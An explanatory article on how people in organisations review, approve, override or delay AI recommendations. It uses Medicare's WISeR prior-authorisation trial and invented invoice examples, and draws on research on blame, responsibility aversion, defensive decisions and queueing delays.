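# How people review and approve AI recommendations in organisations

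## What it means to approve an AI recommendation

Many organisations let an artificial intelligence (AI) system recommend a decision but require a person to accept the recommendation before it takes effect. US health insurance is a well-documented example. In a National Association of Insurance Commissioners survey of 93 insurers in 16 states, 84% reported using AI or machine learning for some task (KFF, *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review*, 2026). In the same survey, 37% reported using it for prior authorisation, the insurer's advance decision on whether to pay for a treatment (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, 2026). Some states forbid a machine to refuse care alone. In Illinois, for example, only a "clinical peer" may refuse a treatment as medically unnecessary.

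The reviewer is the person who must act on the recommendation. Approval, or sign-off, is the reviewer's recorded acceptance of it, and an override is a decision to reject or change it. These words can be confusing in insurance, because a reviewer who approves a recommendation to refuse treatment is turning the patient down. Here, "approve" always refers to the recommendation.

### One request, from doctor to refusal

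In January 2026, Medicare, the public health insurance that covers mainly older Americans, began a trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the trial, in which private companies in six states use AI to review doctors' requests for 13 services. The trial's steps are unusually easy to follow because the government published its instructions.

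Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a doctor in New Jersey who wants Medicare to cover a steroid injection into a patient's spine sends the request and the medical records to the company that reviews these requests, either directly or through the region's Medicare claims contractor. The company checks that the patient and the service belong to the programme, then uses its software and its clinicians to compare the file with Medicare's coverage criteria. If the file meets the criteria, the company issues a "provisional affirmation", valid for 120 days. If the software finds that the file does not meet them, a clinician must carry out a medical review and confirm the finding before the company may refuse the request.

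CMS requires a human to check refusals but not approvals, so a wrongly recommended payment can go through without anyone looking at it. Innovaccer, which handles Ohio, told CMS about a month before the launch that it would automatically approve every request until its software was ready, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS.

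Less is publicly known about what the clinician sees on screen. Mello and colleagues describe insurers' tools that assemble and summarise the evidence, and they worry that the summary leads the reviewer to assume a particular answer is "right". They add that there is little concrete evidence on how well such tools work.

With a recommendation to refuse the injection in front of them, a reviewer has in principle five courses:

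- Approve it. The refusal goes to the doctor, with a copy to the patient.
- Edit it. Since April 2026 a WISeR company can affirm one billing code on a request and refuse another.
- Override it, in which case the company affirms the request.
- Escalate it to someone with more expertise or more power. CMS provides something similar after a refusal: a doctor who resubmits can ask to speak to a clinician with expertise in the patient's condition, and that conversation must lead to a decision, within 24 hours at the latest.
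- Wait, whether to look for more evidence or because other cases come first. CMS expects a decision within three days of receiving the request, or two if delay could endanger the patient's life or health.

In Texas, about 62% of prior authorization requests are approved on first submission and 84% after physician review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. So more than half of the requests not approved at first were approved later. The figures do not separate cases where a physician disagreed with the software and overrode it from cases where a doctor sent in a missing document.

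A refusal letter to the doctor must include a tracking number, a detailed explanation and directions for resubmitting, which the doctor may do any number of times. It must also explain that the doctor can give the injection anyway, submit the claim and appeal once it is denied. The company keeps the documents in case of an appeal. CMS's list of required contents doesn't include the software's original recommendation or the time the clinician spent on the file, so nobody could tell from the letter whether the clinician changed the recommendation or read the file.

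A person or organisation is accountable for a decision if they must answer for it and may be penalised for it. In WISeR, the company carries most of this accountability. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the company earns a share of the savings from each refusal that stands, but nothing from a refusal overturned by a resubmission or an appeal. CMS audits the decisions, reduces payment for inaccurate or late ones, and can remove a company from the programme. EFF found in the released records that a low quality score reduces a company's payment by only 5 to 10%. These penalties all fall on the company. Any consequences for the clinician who signed the decision depend on the employer, the licensing board and the courts.

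### Authority on paper and in practice

Authority is the recognised and practical power to approve, change, refuse or stop a decision. In *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) point out that in research teams that include AI, authority attaches to particular actions. Someone may be allowed to recommend a decision but not approve it, or to find a fault but not halt the work. For example, the WISeR clinician can block a refusal but has no say over the coverage criteria.

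Formal authority is what an organisation can write down, such as a job title or a rule that nothing proceeds without a signature, while practical authority is the ability to refuse when refusing is right. Zheng and colleagues treat approval as substantive only if the reviewer can inspect the evidence and the objections to it, ask for further checks, and override or escalate in practice. Otherwise, the review risks becoming a formality. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) sets a similar standard for managers and warns that a file can identify who signed without explaining the grounds that person accepted, and that even a thoroughly documented process can obscure who holds authority. A name in a log is therefore weak evidence that anyone made a decision.

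Reviewers need enough information and time to have practical authority over an AI recommendation. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* describes a hypothetical university whose AI system sorts students' messages, sets their priority and drafts replies. A member of staff sees a summary and can approve, edit or refer the case. The workflow diagram shows this step as a human decision point, but the summary may leave out the sentence the reviewer needed to see in order to object. Dozens of other cases may also be waiting, with approval the quickest way to get through them.

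The remaining requirement is that reviewers can reject a recommendation without penalty. The penalty can be serious, as when an employer marks down staff who disagree with the software too often. Mello and colleagues report worries that insurers press reviewers to follow AI recommendations closely to cut costs. A smaller penalty is the extra work of rejecting a recommendation when approval takes one click but rejection requires a written justification. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) contrasts two workplaces that receive identical recommendations. In one, a manager decides whether to adopt them. In the other, they are default assignments, and staff may refuse them but must justify doing so.

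Organisational economists make much the same distinction between formal and real authority, and *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) applies it to workers who use AI. It proposes measures that an outsider could check: whether front-line staff can act on a recommendation themselves, whether the AI's output goes to them or to a supervisor, and whether the organisation has a procedure for cases where a worker disagrees with the AI's recommendation.

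People can be held accountable for decisions they had no authority to make. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers in three fields, found that clinicians kept both authority and accountability, because the AI system made suggestions and they made the final decision. In the finance cases, the system made the consequential decision and employees had to explain it to customers. A reviewer who has formal authority but no practical way to reject a recommendation is in a similar position to those employees, except that the signature makes it look as if the reviewer chose. Lawsuits against the insurer Cigna depend on whether doctors who signed claim denials in bulk had reviewed them at all.

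### Two errors and the cost of waiting

A reviewer can err by approving a wrong recommendation or by overriding a right one. Two measures describe how well the reviewer avoids these errors. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer stops. Override accuracy is the share of overrides that led to a better decision than the recommendation would have. One reviewer can score higher than another on one measure and lower on the other. In an invented example, two reviewers each receive the same 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong.

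| | Overrides | Wrong recommendations stopped | Right recommendations overridden | Catch rate | Override accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 12 | 6 | 6 | 60% | 50% |
| Reviewer B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 20% | 100% |

Reviewer B makes 8 errors in total and Reviewer A makes 10, but B approves twice as many wrong recommendations. Which reviewer is better depends on how serious each type of error is. If approving a wrong recommendation denies someone necessary surgery, and a mistaken override costs Medicare the price of an injection, A is clearly better.

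These errors can come from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or from algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject that output even when it is better than one's own judgement. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the broader terms overreliance and underreliance. A single error is not enough to show a tendency. For example, a clinician who reads the whole file and still approves a wrong refusal has made a mistake but has not shown automation bias.

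Neither measure is easy to obtain at work, because the organisation doesn't know which 10 recommendations are wrong. Appeals reveal some of them. Mello and colleagues cite a study of private Medicare plans in which nearly 82% of appealed refusals were wholly or partly overturned. But patients and doctors appeal only a small fraction of refusals, presumably the ones they think they can win, so the figure is a poor guide to the rest. Organisations can get around this by planting errors, which means deliberately inserting wrong recommendations to test whether reviewers notice them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes this method for companies whose AI agents draft consequential decisions, and treats a low catch rate as a sign of rubber-stamping. If the catch rate drops as requests accumulate, planted errors can also reveal approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows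 many repeated requests.

Delay is a drawback even when the decision is correct. The approval delay is the time from when a recommendation appears to when the reviewer decides. It includes queue time, when nobody is working on the case, and checking time, when a reviewer is examining it. If a recommendation appears at nine on Monday morning and a clinician opens it at two on Wednesday afternoon and decides twelve minutes later, the approval delay is a little over 53 hours and the checking time is 12 minutes. WISeR's three-day clock covers a slightly longer period because it starts when the request arrives and so includes the software's work.

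The Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals in April 2026, and they reported that procedures they had once completed in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks just to be approved. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, calls the survey the most detailed public account of the effect on patients. The account comes from hospitals, which also have to do the paperwork, and it does not show how individual patients fared.

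The harm a delay does depends on what happens in the meantime. The New Jersey patient goes without the injection, unless the doctor gives it and risks not being paid. In other systems, a recommendation takes effect by default if nobody answers it, so a reviewer who hesitates has effectively approved it.

### Approving beforehand and monitoring

Organisations can let an AI system act while a person watches and can interrupt it, instead of having a reviewer approve each item before it takes effect. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight in terms of monitoring and intervening. They separate real-time oversight, in which a person halts or corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone studies results over days or weeks and has the system retrained or redesigned. For example, a radiologist might correct an AI-written report on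 one patient, while a designer watches for a slow loss of accuracy across thousands of scans.

Approval and monitoring differ in what happens when the reviewer does nothing. If approval must come first, an inattentive reviewer holds everything up, whereas under monitoring the work continues and errors go through. Monitoring therefore has no approval delay. The nearest equivalent is the time before someone interrupts, during which harm can accumulate.

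WISeR uses both prior approval and later review for doctors' requests. A doctor who submits at least ten requests in an assessment period and has 90% of them affirmed can earn an exemption. Medicare then pays without prior approval, the company requests records for no more than ten claims a year, and Medicare recovers the payment for any that prove unnecessary. A payment is fairly easy to recover but an operation can't be undone, which is one reason Zheng and colleagues would delegate routine, reversible actions broadly and keep stronger authorisation for costly or irreversible ones. Requiring prior approval for everything adds a great deal of work but very little protection, because staff who must approve hundreds of low-risk recommendations soon treat review as routine, as the University of Kent essay argues.

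### The question of slow approvals

On 6 February 2026 CMS told Genzeon, the WISeR company for New Jersey, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some of them 23 days old. EFF found a request elsewhere in the programme that had gone unanswered for 83 days. CMS had promised in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* to take corrective action against companies that missed the 72-hour limit. Genzeon accepted full responsibility. Zyter, the company for Arizona, blamed technical problems for its missing letters and said they had not affected clinical review.

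A slow approval may reflect unclear authority, fear of blame, overload or careful checking. These explanations are hard to test from outside because the timestamp looks the same in each case, yet they call for different remedies. A tighter deadline may clear an idle queue, or it may cut short the only real examination a case was going to get.

Several kinds of evidence help explain how people review AI recommendations. Researchers can use theory to predict when a reviewer gains by checking a recommendation and when by stalling. In experiments, they can change one condition, such as who takes the blame, and observe how reviewers respond, though usually with less at stake than in real work. Natural experiments, in which a rule or deadline changes for only some reviewers, involve real decisions, but other explanations are harder to rule out. System records can separate the time a recommendation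 spent in the queue from the time a reviewer spent checking it, if the system logged both. In interviews, reviewers can describe reasons that logs don't record, such as fears, though they do not always know or admit why they waited. Court cases and regulations establish what counts as a review and who is liable when there was none.

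## When checking is worthwhile and how blame changes the choice

A reviewer who approves an AI recommendation without reading it may be careless, or may have correctly judged that reading it wasn't worth the time. Simple arithmetic shows when a check is worthwhile for the organisation and when it is worthwhile for the reviewer, and the two answers can be very different.

### What a check is worth

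Take an invented company whose AI system recommends which supplier invoices to pay. A reviewer in the accounts department must approve each recommendation and can first compare the invoice with the order and the delivery note. Suppose that:

- 2% of the recommendations are wrong
- a check catches 70% of the wrong ones
- each wrong one that goes through costs the company $5,000
- a check takes 15 minutes, which costs $15.

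Checking pays when error rate × chance of catching an error × loss per error is greater than the cost of checking. With a 2% error rate, a 70% chance of catching an error and a $5,000 loss, the average check saves $70. If it costs $15, the company gains $55. The work won't feel that valuable to the person doing it, because only about 14 of every 1,000 checks stop an error.

The company, not the reviewer, loses $5,000 when it pays a false invoice. Suppose the reviewer would pay $500 to avoid the blame. To them the check is worth 0.02 × 0.7 × $500, or $7, but it still takes $15 worth of time and effort. A reviewer who considered only their own interests would approve without checking, and the recommendation would be right 98 times out of 100.

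The company could increase the blame, but it would have to more than double it, to about $1,071, before checking was worthwhile for the reviewer. Or it could make checking easier. A six-minute check costs $6, less than the $7 the reviewer gains from it. Both approaches have some experimental support. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a study by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people engaged more with an AI's output when verifying it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious.

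Overload raises the cost of a check. If 60 other invoices are waiting, and each loses the company $1 for every quarter-hour of delay, then checking one invoice costs $75 instead of $15, and the company itself would do better to skip it. Weak authority lowers the catch rate, because reviewers can't stop every error they notice. If a manager reverses half of the reviewer's justified overrides, the check is worth only $35 to the company. Reviewers also block some good invoices by mistake. If they block 1% of good invoices, and each mistake costs $1,000, the average check is worth almost $10 less.

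A more accurate AI system makes it harder to keep a reviewer checking. With an error rate of 0.5%, a check is still worth $17.50 to the company but only $1.75 to the reviewer, who would need to fear about $4,286 worth of blame for checking to be worthwhile. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a similar result by Bastani and Cachon, that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI gets more accurate. The paper adds that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare errors. If the catch rate in the example fell to 50%, the check would be worth $12.50 to the company, less than it costs, and even the company should give it up.

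Better accuracy doesn't always reduce the number of harmful approvals either. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because applicants use AI, while better screening halves its error rate. The agency would then wrongly approve 50% more applications than before.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a similar rule, but with an AI reviewing AI-written drafts. The instructions put a full check at 27 minutes and the time lost to a missed error at 10 hours, so a full check saved time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. When told that the error rate was 2%, the reviewer made no checks about three-quarters of the time. At 5%, it checked every line 54% of the time. The experiment shows that a reviewer can roughly follow the arithmetic when given the numbers, but people at work seldom have them.

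In the same experiment, a full check consisted of nine three-minute lookups, but a single lookup caught a third of the planted errors. On these figures, one lookup is worthwhile whenever the error rate is above 1.5%, so at 2% the AI reviewer should usually have done one lookup instead of none. A human reviewer without time to read a whole file might likewise do well to read the page most likely to contain an error.

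### When to override

Once a reviewer has looked at a case, they have some idea of how likely the AI is to be wrong. Call that chance p. Let A be the cost to the reviewer of wrongly approving, and B the cost to the reviewer of wrongly overriding. Approving then has an expected cost of p × A, and overriding has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B. Overriding is the cheaper choice when pA is greater than (1 − p)B, which rearranges to:

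p > B / (A + B)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. The table shows three reviewers who see the same evidence.

| Cost of wrongly approving (A) | Cost of wrongly overriding (B) | Overrides if the chance that the AI is wrong exceeds | Choice at 60% | Choice at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | Override | Approve |
| 1 | 4 | 80% | Approve | Approve |
| 4 | 1 | 20% | Override | Override |

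The reviewer in the second row, who defers to the AI, might work at a company where the head of production complains loudly whenever accounts holds up a genuine invoice. The reviewer in the third row, who refuses the AI's recommendations, might have watched the company dismiss a colleague for approving a false invoice. Both are afraid of blame, but how they respond depends on which mistake they expect to be blamed for, and they may be wrong about that.

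McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, use the same kind of threshold to explain excessive deference. Their decision-maker shares the organisation's aims but suffers an extra penalty for mistakes made by going against the recommendation. The penalty might be an audit or a public backlash. It might also be psychological, because people tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and they measure losses relative to the recommendation.

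Suppose the organisation considers both mistakes equally bad, at 1 each, and the reviewer expects a further penalty of 3 for an override that turns out wrong. B rises from 1 to 4, and the threshold for overriding rises from 50% to 80%. When the chance of an error is between those figures, the reviewer approves recommendations they think are probably wrong. In these cases the organisation gets no benefit from what the reviewer notices and the AI misses, even though it hired a person for that purpose.

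McLaughlin and Spiess propose that if people are afraid to overrule advice to play safe, the system should give that advice less often. It could also answer "don't know" in borderline cases, so that the reviewer has no advice to contradict and no penalty to fear. In their model, these changes can improve decisions even when they withhold information. An organisation that tried this would have to accept getting no recommendation in some of the cases where reviewers most wanted help.

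A reviewer's threshold for overriding the AI also affects how well they appear to perform. A higher threshold raises override accuracy but lowers the catch rate.

### Waiting as a third choice

Now suppose the reviewer can also put the invoice aside. They think there is a 20% chance that the AI's recommendation is wrong. Either mistake would cost the company $5,000 and bring the reviewer blame that they consider as bad as losing $500. Waiting costs the company $2,000, because the supplier stops delivering parts until someone settles the matter. The reviewer would get only a mildly annoyed email, which they consider as bad as losing $50.

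| | Approve | Override | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost to the company | $1,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| Expected cost to the reviewer | $100 | $400 | $50 |

The company would like the reviewer to approve, but the reviewer does best by waiting, which saves the reviewer $50 and costs the company an extra $1,000.

Waiting is best for the reviewer when it costs them less than approving or overriding. This reviewer would wait whenever the chance of an error was between 10% and 90%, while the company would want them to wait only between 40% and 60%. If the reviewer feared both mistakes twice as much, at $1,000 each, the override threshold would stay at 50%, but they would wait at anything from 5% to 95%. An equal increase in the fear of both mistakes therefore leads only to more waiting, which an organisation could miss if it looked only at how often its reviewers approved or overrode.

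The example assumes that the reviewer escapes the decision by waiting, perhaps because a manager takes over the case or the supplier gives up. If the reviewer must eventually decide on the same evidence, waiting costs them $50 and they still face the $100 risk of approving, so they would do better to approve at once. Waiting protects reviewers well only where delays go unpunished and cases tend to lapse or move to someone else.

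*Defensive Administration*, by Battini and Decarolis, describes officials who behave this way, avoiding useful decisions or doing nothing at all because they fear personal losses. Much of administrative law is meant to prevent a different problem, officials serving private interests.

Waiting can also be the right choice for everyone. If a phone call to the supplier would settle the question that afternoon, and the delay would cost the company $200, the company should want the reviewer to call. The difference between this and self-protection is whether the reviewer learns anything in the meantime. *When leaders disclose uncertainty* points out that people who want to delay often cite uncertainty as the reason, so the reviewer's own explanation may not help much in telling the two apart. It also found that people rated leaders as less competent when the leaders expressed uncertainty about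 a choice they had made, which gives a doubtful reviewer a reason not to write "approved, but I'm not sure" on the file.

### Responsibility aversion

Many people become more hesitant when a choice affects others, even if nobody has threatened to punish them. Micah Edelson and four colleagues studied this in an experiment published in *Science* in 2018. Volunteers in small groups played games in which they decided whether to take a risky action for a reward, according to Swissinfo's *Zurich researchers identify cognitive processes that set leaders apart*. The leader of a group could make the choice or hand it over to the group. The outcome affected only the leader in "self" trials and everyone in "group" trials.

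The researchers called the unwillingness to decide for others "responsibility aversion". The University of Zurich's *Lead or Follow* reports that the certainty people wanted before deciding explained the differences between participants, while a liking for gambling or for being in charge did not. People wanted to be surer of the best option when choosing for the group than when choosing for themselves, and the increase was largest in those with the strongest aversion. In the invoice example, this would widen the range in which the reviewer waits or hands the case over. Critics noted that the study did not measure how well anyone led, so a reviewer with little responsibility aversion may simply be quick to make bad decisions.

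*Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion* (Bao, Edelson and Hare, 2026) tested the idea again without the gambling. Participants saw two circles of dots and said which contained more. One circle always held 50 dots and the other between 52 and 74. A correct answer earned money either for the participant alone or for all four members of a group they had got to know beforehand. Participants then rated their confidence, under a payment rule that rewarded honest ratings.

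People were just as accurate when deciding for the group, but they were less confident and roughly 2% slower. Telling them how well they were doing raised their confidence overall and removed most of the slowdown, but they were still less confident when deciding for the group. To test whether the larger sum of money explained these effects, the researchers ran a version in which participants played only for themselves, for either 15 or 60 points. Higher stakes made people slower but no less confident. So the loss of confidence seems to come from being responsible for other people, while some of the slowness comes from having more to lose.

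The additional time did not improve accuracy in any of these versions. A slow approval may therefore not be a careful one, though counting dots is very different from examining a medical file, where an extra ten minutes may turn up a missing test result. A slowdown of about 2% in a decision that takes seconds also can't explain a request that goes unanswered for weeks. If responsibility aversion causes long delays at work, it probably does so by making people put a case aside or pass it on rather than think about it for longer.

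Bao and colleagues found direct evidence that people pass decisions on. In another version of the experiment, participants were told how accurate a panel of experts was and could leave the answer to it. When the experts were right 90% of the time, participants delegated more often if they were deciding for the group, but not when the experts were right 70% of the time. The fall in confidence alone was enough to account for the increase. Even so, most participants kept more decisions than they should have, and lost money, because they liked having control.

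If reviewers treated an AI system like the panel of experts, they would rely on it more when a decision affected others, provided they thought it was very accurate. But reviewers who approve an AI recommendation are still named as having approved it, whereas participants could escape responsibility by delegating, because the experimenters left delegated answers out of the accuracy score they announced to the group.

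### Passing the decision to someone else

Research on delegation suggests that people are more likely to hand off a choice when it affects someone else. Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Jaclyn Perrmann-Graham (2016) asked people to imagine booking a hotel for a business trip, either for themselves or for their boss. They could choose a hotel or leave the choice to an office manager. Northeastern University's *New research explores why people 'pass the buck'* reports that participants delegated more when the room was for the boss, especially when the options were two-star hotels rather than five-star ones. Across several such settings, people were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice for someone else as one for themselves.

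One experiment varied whether the boss would find out who had chosen the hotel. Participants delegated more if the boss would know, which suggests they feared blame. But even when the boss would never know, they delegated more when choosing for the boss than for themselves, so they also wanted to avoid feeling responsible.

Participants also avoided delegating the choice to a more junior colleague, or to anyone if they would remain officially responsible for it. They did not use delays or coin flips, which leave responsibility with the same person, the way they used delegation. This is some evidence that people don't delay decisions to protect themselves, at least when everyone knows whose decision it is. For AI approvals, the findings suggest that a reviewer who fears blame would rather escalate a case to a manager than approve it, because a manager, unlike the software, can take the blame.

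People can shift blame by delegating a decision. In laboratory experiments by Bartling and Fischbacher, people who could punish others for an unfair division of money held the delegate responsible, and being able to shift responsibility was a strong motive for delegating. *Blame the Machine?* reviews similar findings and suggests that concerns about accountability also help predict algorithm aversion.

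Findings differ on whether people care how good the delegate is. In the eight experiments in *Delegating Decisions*, Steffel and Williams found that people handed difficult choices to someone else regardless of that person's expertise, mainly to avoid regretting a choice of their own. In the dot-counting experiment by Bao and colleagues, expertise mattered a lot. The tasks may explain the difference, since Bao and colleagues stated each panel's exact accuracy and paid people for right answers. A reviewer at work is somewhere in between, with a vague idea of how good the AI system is and pay that rarely depends on any one case.

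### Defensive decisions in organisations

Someone makes a defensive decision when they believe one option is best for the organisation but choose another to protect themselves. For example, they might approve a recommendation they think is probably wrong, or delay a case to avoid signing it.

Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A.*, surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. On average, managers said that 2.5 of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. About 80% reported at least one such decision, and 17% said at least half of their decisions were defensive.

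About 300 managers gave usable examples. In 35% of the examples the motive was to avoid conflict with colleagues or subordinates, and in 19% it was pressure from superiors. One manager was fairly sure that a senior member of the team should move elsewhere but kept them on to avoid a confrontation, which had stalled parts of the service for 16 months. Overload led to self-protection in another office, where a manager wrote that staff shortages left too little time to examine the facts, so decisions were "delayed or taken defensively".

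Managers saw fear in others more readily than in themselves. When asked what causes defensive decisions, 11% said that people are afraid, mostly referring to colleagues. None of the examples was about someone being overly afraid. Nearly half of those who suggested a remedy asked for more information or resources, although only 13% of the examples involved a lack of resources and 3% a lack of information. Reviewers who are asked why approvals are slow are likely to talk more about staffing than about fear.

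The survey has several weaknesses. Managers passed the invitation down the hierarchy, and those who suspected their own staff of deciding defensively may not have forwarded it. People may also underreport behaviour that makes them look bad. Artinger and colleagues think both problems make their figures too low. But the questionnaire first told participants that defensive decisions are frequent, which may have encouraged them to find some. Nobody checked whether the option a manager rejected would have been better.

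Teams that looked for the causes of a failure instead of someone to blame reported fewer defensive decisions, but a single survey can't show which came first. Artinger and colleagues said an experiment would help, and two later studies partly answered the question. Marx-Fleck, Junker and colleagues (2021), in *Defensive Decision Making*, surveyed workers twice and found that job insecurity made defensive decisions more likely. Psychological safety, the belief that one can admit a mistake or raise a problem without punishment, made them less likely.

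In an experiment reported in *Coping with uncertainty*, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) gave 315 managers in a large organisation different versions of a workplace scenario. Managers chose more defensively when the scenario combined low psychological safety with a leader who lacked authenticity, meaning openness and consistency with their stated values. An authentic leader made up for low safety but did not reduce defensive choices further where people already felt safe. This is good evidence that the work environment affects what managers say they would do, and somewhat weaker evidence about what they do when their own job is at risk. The researchers estimated that defensive decisions cost the organisation 10.8% of its annual revenue in missed opportunities. They call this a first estimate, and it would be unwise to apply it to other organisations.

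None of these managers was reviewing AI recommendations. The decisions studied were their ten most important of a year, whereas a reviewer may make dozens in a day. The research makes it plausible that reviewers protect themselves at the organisation's expense, but it can't show how often they do.

### What the model leaves out

The reviewer in the invoice example checks only to avoid blame. Real reviewers may also take pride in their work, or feel bad about turning down a patient who needed treatment, which makes checking worth more to them. With $500 of blame at stake, a conscience worth another $600 would make the reviewer check every invoice. An organisation that relies on threats could weaken this motivation if its staff start to see checking as a way to protect themselves. But conscience doesn't always lead to checking. In Steffel's hotel experiments, one reason people handed the decision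 to someone else was that they expected to feel responsible for it.

The model also treats the error rate as known and each check as separate. In practice, an organisation learns the error rate by checking. If the company is unsure whether 0.2% or 5% of its AI system's recommendations are wrong, it can't tell whether a check is worth $7 or $175, and it may be sensible to check a few hundred invoices to find out. According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), as errors become rare in AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, checks do less to catch errors and more to keep users from trusting the system too much. In *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, Dixon (2026) lets the organisation continually adjust how much weight it gives to the AI's recommendation and how much to an independently validated alternative. The adjustment depends on the system's record and the risk involved,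 and it doesn't take the AI's stated confidence at face value. Dixon tested this on simulations and past market data, so it is still unclear how well busy staff could follow it.

Reviewers and AI systems can also make the same mistakes. The 70% catch rate may hold for arithmetic slips, which a person can see from the order. But if half of the wrong recommendations come from forged delivery notes that the reviewer also relies on, the reviewer will catch none of those errors. The overall catch rate will then fall to 35%, and the value of a check from $70 to $35.

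Reviewers who see the AI's answer first can repeat errors they would not have made on their own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), who gave participants case files on defendants awaiting trial, with or without a computer-generated risk score. The score did not make participants' decisions more accurate. Participants anchored on it, and in some conditions the racial disparity in their decisions widened. A reviewer who anchors on the AI's answer may spend the full 15 minutes on a file and still agree with a wrong recommendation. A company that wants to know what share of errors its reviewers catch should therefore plant both convincing and obvious errors in the documents they use.

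## What a slow approval can mean

A late approval looks the same in a company's records whether the cause is unclear authority, fear of blame, overload or careful checking. To tell these causes apart, someone has to find out what happened during the delay.

### The parts of an approval delay

Imagine that the AI system recommends paying an invoice at nine on Monday morning and a manager approves it at five on Friday afternoon, 40 working hours later. In between, the reviewer asked the warehouse for a missing delivery note and then escalated the case. The manager noticed a wrong order number, which the purchasing department had to correct. The time might divide like this:

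| Part of the delay | Working time | What would shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the reviewer | 12 hours | More reviewers or fewer cases |
| Reviewer checks the invoice | 20 minutes | Clearer documents |
| Request for information: waiting for the delivery note | 9 hours | A quicker warehouse |
| Escalation: waiting for the manager | 14 hours | Letting the reviewer decide |
| Manager checks the invoice | 10 minutes | Better notes from the reviewer |
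| Rework: purchasing corrects the order | 1 hour 30 minutes | Fewer mistakes in orders |
| Waiting for the manager again | 3 hours | Letting the reviewer approve corrected invoices |

Checking took only 30 minutes of the week. The wait for the delivery note also counts as queue time if the request is sitting in an inbox, but the company should record it separately, because adding a reviewer wouldn't make the warehouse send the note any sooner.

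Researchers can reconstruct some of these parts from the logs of an organisation's computer systems. Lashkevich, Milani and colleagues (2022), in *Why am I Waiting?*, divide the waiting time before each step into five causes:

- Batching: the case waits until enough similar ones have accumulated.
- Contention: the person who will do the work is busy with cases that arrived earlier.
- Prioritisation: that person is busy with cases that arrived later.
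- Unavailability: that person is off shift.
- Extraneous factors: anything the log can't explain.

In 225 factory cases analysed with this method, work took up only about 7% of the total time. Unavailability caused 57% of the waiting and batching caused 22%. Contention, where a case waits behind a backlog of earlier jobs, caused just 4%.

The method is less reliable for the causes that matter most in approvals. Lashkevich and colleagues tested it on 32 simulated logs in which they knew the causes of waiting. It found every cause they had put in, but it also reported 17 that they hadn't put in. In some of these false alarms, something outside the log delayed a case and the worker handled later cases in the meantime, and the method classified this as prioritisation. A reviewer who puts off a risky invoice out of fear and works on the easy ones would leave the same pattern in the log.

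Unclear authority is just as hard to detect. The method explains a wait using the shifts and workload of whoever eventually did the work. If an invoice waits a week because three departments each think it belongs to another, the method may attribute the delay to the workload of the person who finally took it. Models that predict waiting times have a similar limitation. Those in *How Will My Business Process Unfold?* (2025) use staff workload and availability, and the paper leaves batching, priorities and outside events to future work.

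Many systems record when a case was assigned and closed, but not when anyone opened it. A case that sat in a queue for three days and was then reviewed for ten minutes looks the same in the log as one that someone studied for three days.

### A queue with one reviewer

Queues can cause long delays even when everyone knows who decides and nobody is afraid. Suppose one reviewer receives an average of nine invoices an hour, arriving at random moments. Checks take six minutes on average, but they vary a lot, with most being short and a few long. The reviewer takes the invoices in order of arrival and never stops working while one is waiting.

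In the standard mathematical model of such a queue, the average time in hours from arrival to decision is:

1 / (invoices the reviewer can check per hour − invoices that arrive per hour)

The reviewer can check ten invoices an hour and nine arrive each hour, so an invoice takes an hour on average. Six minutes of that is checking and the other 54 minutes is waiting. Invoices wait even though the reviewer has an average of six free minutes an hour, because they arrive in clusters and the reviewer can't save up idle minutes from a quiet spell to use in a busy one.

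| Average check | Invoices the reviewer can check per hour | Average time to a decision | Waiting time within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 15 | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 12 | 20 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 6 minutes | 10 | 1 hour | 54 minutes |
| 6.5 minutes | 9.2 | 4 hours 20 minutes | About 4 hours 14 minutes |
| 7 minutes | 8.6 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

At seven minutes per check, invoices arrive faster than the reviewer can review them. The shortfall is only about 17 invoices in a 40-hour week, but after ten weeks about 190 would be waiting, and a new one would take nearly three working days to reach the front. In a real office, the reviewer would soon start hurrying, or suppliers would start telephoning and the most insistent would have their invoices checked first.

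Approvals that used to take an hour now take days because the reviewer has started spending one more minute on each invoice. A manager who saw only the totals could easily conclude that nobody is willing to make a decision. Requiring a second signature would put each invoice through a second queue, whereas hiring a second reviewer to share the work would bring the average time below ten minutes, even at seven minutes per check.

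Variation between checks also lengthens the wait. If every check took exactly six minutes, the average wait would be 27 minutes instead of 54, because no invoice would have to wait behind an unusually long check. An organisation might therefore shorten its queue by sending complicated cases to a separate reviewer, without asking anyone to work faster.

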